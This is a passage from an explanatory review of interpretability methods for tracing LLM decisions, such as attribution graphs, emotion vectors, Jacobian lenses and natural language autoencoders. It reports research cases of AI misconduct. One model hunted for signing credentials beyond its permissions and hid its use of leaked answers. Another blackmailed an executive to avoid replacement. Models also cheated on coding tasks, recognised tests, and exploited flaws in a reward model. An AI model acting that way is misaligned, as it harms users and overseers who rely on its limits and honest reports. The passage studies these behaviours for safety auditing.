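The models wrote better when the prompt asked them to and worse for a harmful cause, so they had room to improve and the judges could see differences. The null result therefore means that the preferences didn't work as incentives. This may be because developers train assistants to work equally hard whoever benefits, in which case the preferences might still affect other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman describe a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A model that reliably ranks healthy babies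 above sick ones might therefore still give no weight to the risk to the fetus when a woman asks about ibuprofen.

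## Tracing the considerations behind real models' decisions

To find out what influenced a particular answer, researchers have to follow the model's computation from the prompt to the output, because its choices between hypothetical outcomes don't show this. The most detailed method so far produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt.

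### Building a readable stand-in

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace a model's neurons with learned features. A sparse autoencoder would not be enough for this, because it rebuilds an activation without reproducing the step that computed it. Their *cross-layer transcoder* reads the residual stream before an MLP and learns to predict what the MLP will output. Each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

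a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ), and ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ.

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. E and D are learned tables, and JumpReLU keeps a value if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. As with sparse autoencoders, training penalises both prediction errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

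The result is an imperfect copy of the model. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the best copy chose the same next token as the model only half the time. The test prompts were ones that the model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add *error terms* to the copy, which make up the difference between the real MLP outputs and the predicted ones. They also hold the attention shares and rescaling factors fixed at their values from the model's own run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt.

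With those quantities fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (strength of the connection from s to t on this prompt).

The influences on a feature add up to its total input, but an influence in the graph can differ from the effect of removing its source. Suppose a feature for "risk to the fetus" has a threshold of 1 and receives 1.6 from "NSAID", 0.9 from "late pregnancy" and −0.3 from an error term. The total is 2.2, so the feature is active at 2.2. The graph attributes 1.6 of this to "NSAID", but without the NSAID the total would be 0.6, which is below the threshold, and the feature would drop to 0.

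Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues discard the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, while the share of the behaviour explained falls by only 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so a person groups related features and labels the groups.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", alongside a shortcut that skipped the state. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". *ADAG* (2026), which automates the grouping and labelling, notes that Arora and colleagues found a very similar two-step path in Llama 3.1 8B. Because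 that study traced neurons, the intermediate step is unlikely to be an artefact of the transcoder. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since rebuilt the method for small open models.

### What the graphs leave out

An error term has no inputs in the graph. If the stage of pregnancy affected an answer through something the transcoder didn't capture, the graph would show an unexplained effect on the answer and no link to the pregnancy.

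Because the method fixes the attention shares, the graph shows what information the attention heads moved, but not why they moved it. Ameisen and colleagues had the small model abbreviate "The National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already supplied, and it correctly added "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mattered mainly by directing the attention heads.

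A copy that gives the same output as the model may also reach it by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model with known logic. The transcoder can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations, and the usual penalties on active features can encourage this. There is also preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different explanations of the same behaviour. Because this error removes intermediate steps, a graph that shows no intermediate diagnosis would be weak evidence that the model had not made one.

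Each standard graph also explains only one token of one reply. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) extends the approach to whole turns of a conversation. Researchers gave a model 12 paragraphs of instructions and asked it eight questions, each written to make a particular paragraph relevant. For example, a multiplication problem was paired with the instruction to solve maths step by step. The relevant paragraph's share of the influence was higher for every one of these questions than for a neutral question. This was an easy test because the relevant paragraph was obvious in each case, but a method that assigned influence at random would have failed it.

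Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and even in these cases they explain only a small fraction of what the model did.

### An unstated diagnosis

One of their cases is similar to the ibuprofen question. A 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model has to name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers are "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). The prompt doesn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, but both answers are signs of it.

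In the graph, features for the woman's pregnancy, symptoms and test results activated a group of features for preeclampsia. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other signs of the disorder, including the two that the model was most likely to name. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts were also active, though the model had weaker evidence for this explanation.

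The researchers tested this account by inhibiting the preeclampsia features in the real model. The features for preeclampsia's symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

The new answer is better evidence than the change in the symptom features. In these experiments, the researchers hold features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so some changes before that layer match the graph by construction. The method doesn't guarantee that the model's answer will also match. The model moved to the other diagnosis in the graph rather than to an arbitrary symptom, which fits the proposed account in detail.

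The case therefore gives good evidence that the model used the preeclampsia features and that they made it more likely to ask about vision. The evidence about what the features represent is weaker. Some respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia", others to its symptoms or to general discussion of the condition, but such examples don't establish the features' precision and recall. The researchers also describe the graph as partial, so it doesn't rule out other influences on the answer.

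*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats the case as evidence of understanding, because the connections between the model's features match the real connections between the disorder and its symptoms. But the model might have learned only that visual disturbances go with preeclampsia. A doctor who could ask only one question would ask about a symptom that distinguishes preeclampsia from the most likely alternative. To test whether the model does this too, researchers could describe patients with the same leading diagnosis but different alternatives, and see whether the model changes its question.

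In another of the medical cases, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model asked about chest pain. Features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart, both made the model more likely to ask this. The heart failure features received input from the breathlessness and swelling, but the acute coronary syndrome features received only weak input from the man's symptoms.

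Asking about chest pain is sensible here because the answer helps to distinguish the two conditions. In its explanation, the model wrote that chest pain would raise suspicion of a life-threatening condition. Lindsey and colleagues found features that contributed to the model's question, but they could not tell from the graph whether the model had considered how chest pain would distinguish the two diagnoses, or whether the danger it cited had influenced its choice.

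### Deciding whether to answer

For some decisions, the graphs show influences on both sides. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model. Features related to sports pushed it towards naming a sport, but "can't answer" features pushed it more strongly towards an apology, which it gave.

The "can't answer" features seem to be active by default whenever a user talks to the assistant. Features for familiar people and known answers suppress them, which lets the model say that Michael Jordan plays basketball. When the researchers activated the suppressing features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

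This intervention shows that a signal that the answer is known makes the model more likely to answer. It is less clear how much that signal normally affects its decision. Most of the other interventions also supported the explanation, but activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to make changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity, and they conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

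The same mechanism may explain why the model, when asked to name a paper written by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, mistakenly named a famous one he did not co-write. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that the familiar name had led the model to treat the question as one it could answer. This would meet Harding's misrepresentation criterion, because a state that normally indicates that the model knows the answer was active when it did not. For a similar reason, a model could give confident advice about taking a drug at 32 weeks of pregnancy if its training data included a lot about the drug but little about its effects at that stage.

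### How a harmful purpose changes the answer

In the harm-pressure study, announcing a harmful purpose cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on 129 two-choice questions from 100% to 48.1%, and suppressing one refusal feature raised it back to 93%. An ordinary attribution graph would miss the main mechanism, because that mechanism depends on which tokens the attention heads attend to.

Anthropic traced this to attention heads that normally select the right option. Several features contribute to a head's query and to each option's key, so the researchers could divide the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Normally, a "need an answer" feature in the query and a "correct answer" feature in the key raise the score of the right option. The head then copies that option's letter forward.

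The researchers tested three explanations for the wrong answers.

| Possible explanation | What it predicts | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful purpose changes which option the model treats as correct | The "correct answer" feature is more active on the wrong option | It was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases |
| The heads select the right option and a later step reverses the choice | The heads still attend more to the right option | They often attended more to the wrong one |
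| Refusal features interfere with the heads | Suppressing those features restores attention to the right option | Attention and accuracy largely recovered |

The 93% in the table is a separate measurement from the accuracy after suppression, although the figures are the same.

The refusal feature is normally active when the assistant detects a harmful request and offers an alternative. In the query, it barely interacted with the "correct answer" feature, but its interaction with features for harmful text in the key lowered the attention score. That interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features.

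A made-up example shows how this can change an answer. Suppose the right option normally has a score of 3 and the wrong one a score of 1. If we ignore the rest of the prompt, the softmax gives the right option 88% of the attention. Now suppose the user's purpose makes the right option look more harmful, so the refusal feature lowers its score by 2.5 and the wrong option's by only 0.2. The scores are now 0.5 and 0.8, and the right option gets 43% of the attention. The model still represents which option is correct, but the head reads more from the wrong one.

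Suppressing the refusal feature only in the queries of some middle-layer heads restored accuracy equally well. This supports the proposed route more specifically than suppressing the feature everywhere would. Overall, the intervention recovered about 87% of the lost accuracy:

(93 − 48.1) / (100 − 48.1) ≈ 0.87.

The study provides unusually complete evidence for a claim about a decision because it identifies the feature and the heads, shows that changing them affects the answers, and measures the size of the effect. The result for the feature that detects harm is less clear. Suppressing it on the right option did not reliably restore the answer, but activating it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that several features across many layers may contribute to the judgment of harm. They also found that parts of the activations not captured by their features interacted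 with the refusal feature.

The evidence doesn't show that the model deliberately gives wrong answers to people with harmful purposes. Its score of 48.1% is about what guessing would give, while always choosing the wrong option would give a score close to 0%. Interference with the heads explains the score well, but a model that deliberately answered about half of the questions wrongly would get the same average, so the score alone can't rule that out. The study also covers only one model and a short, artificial kind of question.

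The study also does not explain where the behaviour came from. The *base model*, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, answered every question correctly despite the harmful purpose. Training as an assistant may have created the mechanism or extended one that already existed.

The same refusal feature interacts negatively with a feature that responds when users list medical symptoms. The model often declines to diagnose these users and sends them to a doctor. According to Anthropic, the heads don't attend to the symptoms by default in these cases, at least partly because of similar interactions. When the model gives a pregnant woman a cautious answer, it might therefore be giving less weight to the details of her case, even if it represents them correctly.

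### A risk feature that works in both directions

It can be easier to tell what a feature responds to than what it does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners, gives several examples. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety.

In one episode, an early version of the model had to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but it lacked the credentials to sign. When it reported this, the user replied that it had done this before. The model then searched the file system for credentials and tried to extract them from the memory of another running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at intervals, most strongly when the model proposed reading that memory.

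Suppressing this feature and strengthening it both reduced the model's search for credentials. Suppressing it led the model to continue with ordinary methods without considering the search. Strengthening it often led the model to describe the task as unsafe and decline to continue. These results don't fit a feature that works as a warning, because suppressing it should have made the model more aggressive, or one that promotes risky actions, because strengthening it should have done so.

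In some other situations, strengthening the feature moderately made the unwanted action more common, and strengthening it further made the action rarer. Anthropic proposes that the feature represents both a type of action and its bad connotations, so that a small increase in its activity makes the model consider the action and a large increase makes it refuse. The emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". This supports the explanation only weakly, because their cosine similarity to the feature was just 0.13, where 1 means the same direction.

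A single signed weight would misdescribe this feature. Researchers who strengthened it by only one amount could conclude that it promotes or prevents bad behaviour, depending on the amount. Steering also adds the direction at every token, whereas the feature switched on and off in the original episode. The evidence that the model uses the feature is good, but its role depends on its strength and the situation.

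Anthropic speculates that the model continued because its drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. This would be a type B claim with two opposing considerations. Features for persisting after failure, trying a fallback method and finding a reward were active during the search, but their activity alone doesn't show how much either consideration affected the decision. Suppressing the persistence features and checking whether the model stopped would test this more directly.

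The features also don't show whether the model judged its actions to be wrong. According to the card, evidence from this episode suggests some awareness of risk or of crossed boundaries, but doesn't clearly show that the model knew the actions were wrong. In the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says its analyses indicate that the model is aware, while taking reckless actions, that they are transgressive. A claim like this depends on the difference between representing a rule violation and judging one's own action to be one. In another Mythos Preview episode, a feature for policy violations was active while text readouts of the model's activations suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate.

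The timing of feature activations can sometimes help reconstruct an incident. An early version of the model was told not to read database records containing the answer to its task, but its search query was too broad and returned the answer. No concerning features were active while the model wrote the query, but features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The model then used the answer and chose a wider margin of error so that the result would look less suspicious.

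Anthropic concludes that the access was probably accidental but the concealment was deliberate. The features were inactive before the answer appeared. That alone would be weak evidence that the access was accidental, because features often fail to activate when what their labels describe is present. The evidence is stronger here because related features did activate later in the same episode.

Anthropic also found that features' causal effects often changed during the model's later training, so a role that researchers establish in one version may not hold in the next. In some cases, searching the training data for similar commands explained an unwanted behaviour better than the internal analysis did, because training had directly rewarded closely related actions.

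### Desperation, calm and blackmail

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes related experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote short stories, each about a character experiencing one of 171 emotions. Researchers recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories, then used those activations to calculate a direction for each emotion, called an *emotion vector*. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything.

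In one test of what the vectors represent, a user said they had taken a dose of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, and asked for advice. As the dose rose towards life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Only the number changed between prompts, so the vectors were not just responding to alarming words. Repeating the test with a harmless quantity, such as the number of pages in a book, would help to rule out a general response to large numbers.

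In the blackmail test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the affair for blackmail in 22% of runs across similar scenarios. The released version rarely does so.

The "desperate" vector was active both when the model read desperate emails from other characters and when it considered its own options, so a high reading alone doesn't show whose desperation the model is representing. Steering provides causal evidence that the vectors affect decisions, because strengthening "desperate" made blackmail more common and strengthening "calm" made it rarer. The same vectors had similar effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly. When "desperate" was strengthened, the model's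 reasoning sometimes stayed composed while it cheated more, so the tone of its writing would not have revealed the influence.

The system card for Mythos Preview describes similar experiments on destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Researchers cut off real transcripts just before such an action and let an earlier version of the model continue them with different emotion vectors added. The results differ from what the blackmail test might suggest.

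| Model and behaviour | Change | Effect on the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, blackmail | More "desperate" | More common |
| Sonnet 4.5, blackmail | More "calm" | Rarer |
| Sonnet 4.5, blackmail | Less "nervous" | More common |
| Sonnet 4.5, blackmail | Moderately more "anger" | More common |
| Mythos Preview, destructive actions | More "peaceful" or "relaxed" | More common |
| Mythos Preview, destructive actions | More "frustration" or "paranoia" | Rarer |

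At high strength, "anger" instead led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat.

The models, tasks and emotions differ, so the results don't contradict each other. But they show that an emotion's pleasant-sounding label doesn't tell you whether steering with it will make behaviour safer. In Mythos Preview, steering with the positive emotions reduced deliberation before an action, and steering with the negative ones increased it. Vectors for careful character traits, such as "cautious" and "analytical", also increased deliberation and made destructive actions rarer. In transcripts without steering, positive emotions tended to be more active before destructive actions than before the model stopped to think, which suggests that the effect isn't just a product of steering.

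An emotion vector may therefore influence a decision without being a reason for either option. In the simple formula for z, a consideration such as harm to the fetus contributes its own term. "Relaxed" might instead make the model less likely to consider the harm, or make it give the harm less weight. A change in how readily the model says yes would not show which of these had happened. Researchers would also have to vary the harm while keeping the emotion fixed, and check whether the answer became less sensitive to the harm.

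*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to calling these representations "functional emotions". In people and animals, an emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. The paper argues that Claude's representations affect its output without doing this. The changes in Mythos Preview's deliberation resemble one part of that reorganisation, though Mythos Preview is a different model from the one the paper discusses. Claim B doesn't depend on this dispute, because it requires only that the representation affect the decision.

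The size of the effect in the original runs is less certain. Adding the desperation vector can increase blackmail, but this doesn't show how much of the 22% blackmail rate came from desperation already present. Researchers could estimate that by reducing the vector only to its level in matched scenarios without the threat of replacement.

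## Translating internal activity into words

Researchers needed a list of emotions before they could steer with "desperate", and a dictionary of learned features before they could trace a path to preeclampsia. Some newer tools need neither and can turn any activation into a list of words, a short description or the answer to a question. An auditor who has no idea what influenced the ibuprofen answer could start with one of these tools. However, people can easily believe a fluent description of an activation even though it is hard to check.

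### Which words an activation makes more likely

The *Jacobian lens*, which Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons, lists the words that a model would become more likely to say, now or later, if an activation were slightly stronger. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, build it from Jacobians, which are tables of small effects. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final residual stream when one number at layer ℓ changes slightly. The researchers computed these effects on a thousand prompts, from each position t to itself and to later positions t′, and averaged them:

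J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

To read an activation, they multiply it by this table, rescale the result, and convert it into probabilities using the model's own list of numbers for each token, W_U:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The tokens with the highest scores form the readout. An older tool, the *logit lens*, leaves out J_ℓ and so treats an activation from the middle of the network as if it came from the last layer. The two lenses give similar readouts in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens also works in earlier ones.

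The averaging matters because a single prompt can give a representation an unusual effect. Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer "blue" whenever a text mentions an organ. On that prompt, strengthening a kidney representation makes "blue" more likely, so a table computed from it alone would translate the representation as "blue". Hardly any other prompt has this rule, so averaging almost removes the effect on "blue" but keeps the effect on "kidney". However, the lens then shows what a state usually leads to, which may differ from what it leads to on the prompt under study.

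At each layer, the lens provides one direction for every token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so an activation can be written as a sum of these directions in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at once, usually no more than 25, and no negative strengths:

h_J = a₁v₁ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0.

The *J-space* is the set of all such sums, and an activation's J-space component is the point in that set closest to the activation. The researchers compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models experience anything.

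### Swapping a spider for an ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the readout contains "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the activation pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two strengths, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then answered "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swapping that step with a randomly chosen alternative produced the answer matching the alternative in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

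The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so an answer of "ant" would have shown little. The answer "6" shows that later layers used the swapped concept to look up a fact. The direction for "spider" might have contained some of the direction for "8", but then swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should have worked at the same depth, and swapping the animals worked about 17% earlier in the network.

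The researchers also represented the middle step without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied it in different ways. They then split this representation into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component usually accounted for 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the swap from altering the J-space later in the computation.

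That is good evidence that the model uses these representations to answer questions with several steps, but other tasks gave different results. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages that didn't name the language they were written in, such as Spanish, and swapped the model's internal representation of that language's name for another's. In a second experiment, they changed the model's representation of the length of a line of text.

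| Task | Is the relevant word in the readout? | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language, or a famous author who wrote in it | Yes | The answer follows the swap |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Almost none |
| State the length of the line | Yes | The answer follows the swap |
| Break the next line at the right width | No | Almost none |

Two of these results matter for claim B because they show that the readout can include a word that doesn't contribute to the output and omit a consideration that does. When the model continues a Spanish passage, "Spanish" is in the readout but has almost no influence through the J-space. When the model breaks a line, it uses the line's length, although no number is in the readout.

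When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but scores on a broad multiple-choice exam barely changed. If a model has simply learned to associate ibuprofen and late pregnancy with "avoid", it may reach its advice without using the J-space, whatever words the readout shows.

### A protein, an overdose and a staged test

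When Sonnet 4.5 read a protein's raw amino acid sequence, the lens showed words for the protein's biological function. This is relevant to claim A because the prompt didn't state the function, so the model had to supply it. But this is one illustrative prompt, and the model could have memorised a well-known sequence together with its description. Protein databases would allow a much stronger test, as they did for ESM-2's features, especially if the test included sequences unlike any in the training data.

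Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example closer to the woman's question, in which a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of a medicine, apparently unaware of the danger. "WARNING" and "dangerous" appear in the readout while the model is still processing the message. Before the model was trained as an assistant, they appeared only once it started writing a reply. A similar readout for the ibuprofen question would suggest that the model registers a danger before the first word of its answer, but it wouldn't show whether the danger was to the fetus or whether registering it affected the advice.

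Researchers have also used the lens to identify a consideration to test. In a version of the blackmail test, "fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues collected such words from six versions of the scenario and removed the words' directions from Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. They then ran each version 30 times.

| | Normal model | After removing the "being tested" directions |
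|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

This comes close to a complete type B claim. The representation of being tested made the model less likely to blackmail, and removing it changed the decision in about 7% of runs. In most of the other runs the model still declined, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong. But the removal took out about thirty directions at every position, so some of the 7% could come from disturbing the model in general. The natural comparison is to remove the same number of unrelated word directions.

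The same transcripts show that words in the readout can mislead when nobody tests them. Just before Sonnet 4.5 began its reply, the readout included "leverage", "threatening", "assassination" and "murder". The first two might suggest that the model was considering blackmail. The unmodified model attempted neither blackmail nor murder in any of the 180 runs. The words may reflect the kind of story the model recognised, an option it rejected, or its view of what was about to happen to it.

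### Words the lens cannot show

Each direction belongs to one token, so a concept that takes several tokens has no single direction. "Kidney" may have one, but the ductus arteriosus would appear only through related words such as "heart" or "vessel". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the idea to phrases. Its method generates candidate phrases from the source text and a clue about the first token, derives a direction for each, and ranks the candidates against the activation. It can't return a phrase that isn't among the candidates.

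In roughly the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens produces mostly noise. Either those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or the lens can't read what they hold. In the last few layers, the readout mainly predicts the next token. The useful layers in between hold around 25 active word directions at a time, which explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The swaps show that this small share can matter a great deal, but the readout leaves most of the activity undescribed.

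Even a complete list would consist of separate words. Like the labels of active features, these words couldn't distinguish a judgment that ibuprofen is harmful from a doubt about whether it is.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, produces whole phrases. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapt two copies of the model under study. The first, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description. The second, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version:

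loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is the verbalizer's description of h and AR is the reconstructor.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a small error. Researchers report success as the *fraction of variance explained*,

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the NLA's error is 3, the FVE is 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

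Nobody has the correct description of an activation, so the loss can't reward one, and it doesn't reward readable English either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on text by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the passages behind the activations and guessed what a language model would be attending to. This stage alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Later training penalised the verbalizer for departing too far from the style of that text. The descriptions therefore start as another model's guesses about a text, and those guesses could influence which explanations the verbalizer tends to give.

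Some evidence shows that descriptions draw on the activation. *NLAs read thoughts beyond the J-space* describes a test where a researcher added a concept to the activations of a neutral text. When the concept made up a minor part of the activation, the NLA's description named it 46% of the time, and never without the addition. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess facts about a text's origin, such as the writer's native language or the period in which a book was written. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The activations contained information that the model could not report directly, and the descriptions included some of it.

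### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

A verbalizer could write "heart" whenever the activation represents a kidney and "kidney" whenever it represents a heart. If the reconstructor learned to switch the words back, it would rebuild every activation as well as before, so the score would stay the same even though every description of either organ would be false. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that a consistent relabelling of this kind leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, so no score, however high, guarantees that a reader will learn the truth.

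Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish identifying something from describing it. "The patient in bed 12" is enough for a nurse to find the right person, but it doesn't describe the illness. A reconstructor likewise needs only enough information to find the right activation.

Real NLAs can behave somewhat like this. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* deliberately started one with bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. After training, 99.3% of its statements were implausible, yet it rebuilt activations almost as well as an NLA with a normal start. The normal NLA's share of plausible statements also fell, from 21% at the start of training to 7.6% at the end. Both NLAs read the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, so the figures may not carry over to large models. The study counts plausible statements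 rather than true ones because nobody knows what the activations contain.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which makes a code based on exact wording unlikely. But these changes leave any false claims in place, so this doesn't test whether the descriptions are true.

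### Invented detail

Readers can at least check a description's claims about the prompt against the prompt itself. Anthropic's NLAs were more reliable about themes than about details. One description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of a prompt that contained nothing like it. A description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and that their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

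For medical questions, a correct theme may not be enough. The advice to the woman depends on the drug and the stage of pregnancy, and a description that mentioned naproxen in the second trimester would get both wrong, even though it would have the right theme, a painkiller in pregnancy.

Denamganaï measured how well a reader could catch such errors. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts and then altered one or two claims in each to make false rivals. Another language model had to pick out the true account using only a description of one activation. Some rivals look wrong even without evidence, so the study also ran the test with a description from a different conversation. It reported how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the right description closed:

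gain = (score − score with the wrong description) / (1 − score with the wrong description).

A rise from 0.56 to 0.615, for example, is a gain of about 12%.

| What the judge read | Gain |
|---|---|
| NLA description, Qwen2.5-7B | 12% |
| NLA description, Gemma-3-12B | about 25% |
| Activation oracle's answer, Gemma-3-12B | 19% |
| Logit lens readout | at most 7% |
| The conversation itself | 92–100% |

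Readers of the Qwen descriptions gained between 58% and 74% when the rivals came from unrelated conversations. Readers could therefore use the descriptions to recognise a conversation, but rarely to correct a detail. Each description came from one activation near the end of the conversation, and descriptions from several tokens might work better.

Developers can also reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model compare each description with the text and score its claims. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. Doing it for a short period at the end worked better, raising accuracy with only a small increase in vagueness. The scoring model ignored claims it couldn't check, including those about the inner state of the model being described. So this training improves the claims readers could already verify,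 and their accuracy may lead readers to trust unsupported claims in the same description.

Their study also found that after the first hundred rounds of training, descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the technique behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving.

### What auditors found with NLAs

The tools have nevertheless produced real discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message. The NLA descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the reply, which led researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They confirmed this when they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

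Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more controlled trial. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor then had to discover this motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the motive, so an auditor using that layer could have missed it.

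NLA descriptions also suggested that models suspect a test more often than they mention one in writing. This suspicion appeared in the descriptions for 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. It appeared more often when researchers steered the model towards the idea of a test, and tended to appear less often when they made prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation that a prompt looks artificial would produce the same pattern without being a belief about tests. The measure can also miss suspicions. In the blackmail scenario, it detected fewer than the model had written down, because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply.

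Editing a description gives some causal evidence. When Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit", researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This shows that the reconstructor can turn an idea into a change in activation that affects the model's output. As with any steering, it is weaker evidence that the original description accurately described the model's plan.

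### Asking a question about an activation

In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues introduced *activation oracles*, which answer questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. An oracle is a further-trained copy of the model. Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder, and the activation h is added to the oracle's own state r at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

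r_new = r + ‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖.

Unlike an NLA, an oracle learns from correct answers to its training questions. Some of these questions are about a hidden instruction the model received, some need a yes or no, and some ask for the words just before or after the activation. But correct answers are available only when researchers can establish them some other way, which they can seldom do for a question like "Did harm to the fetus change this advice?"

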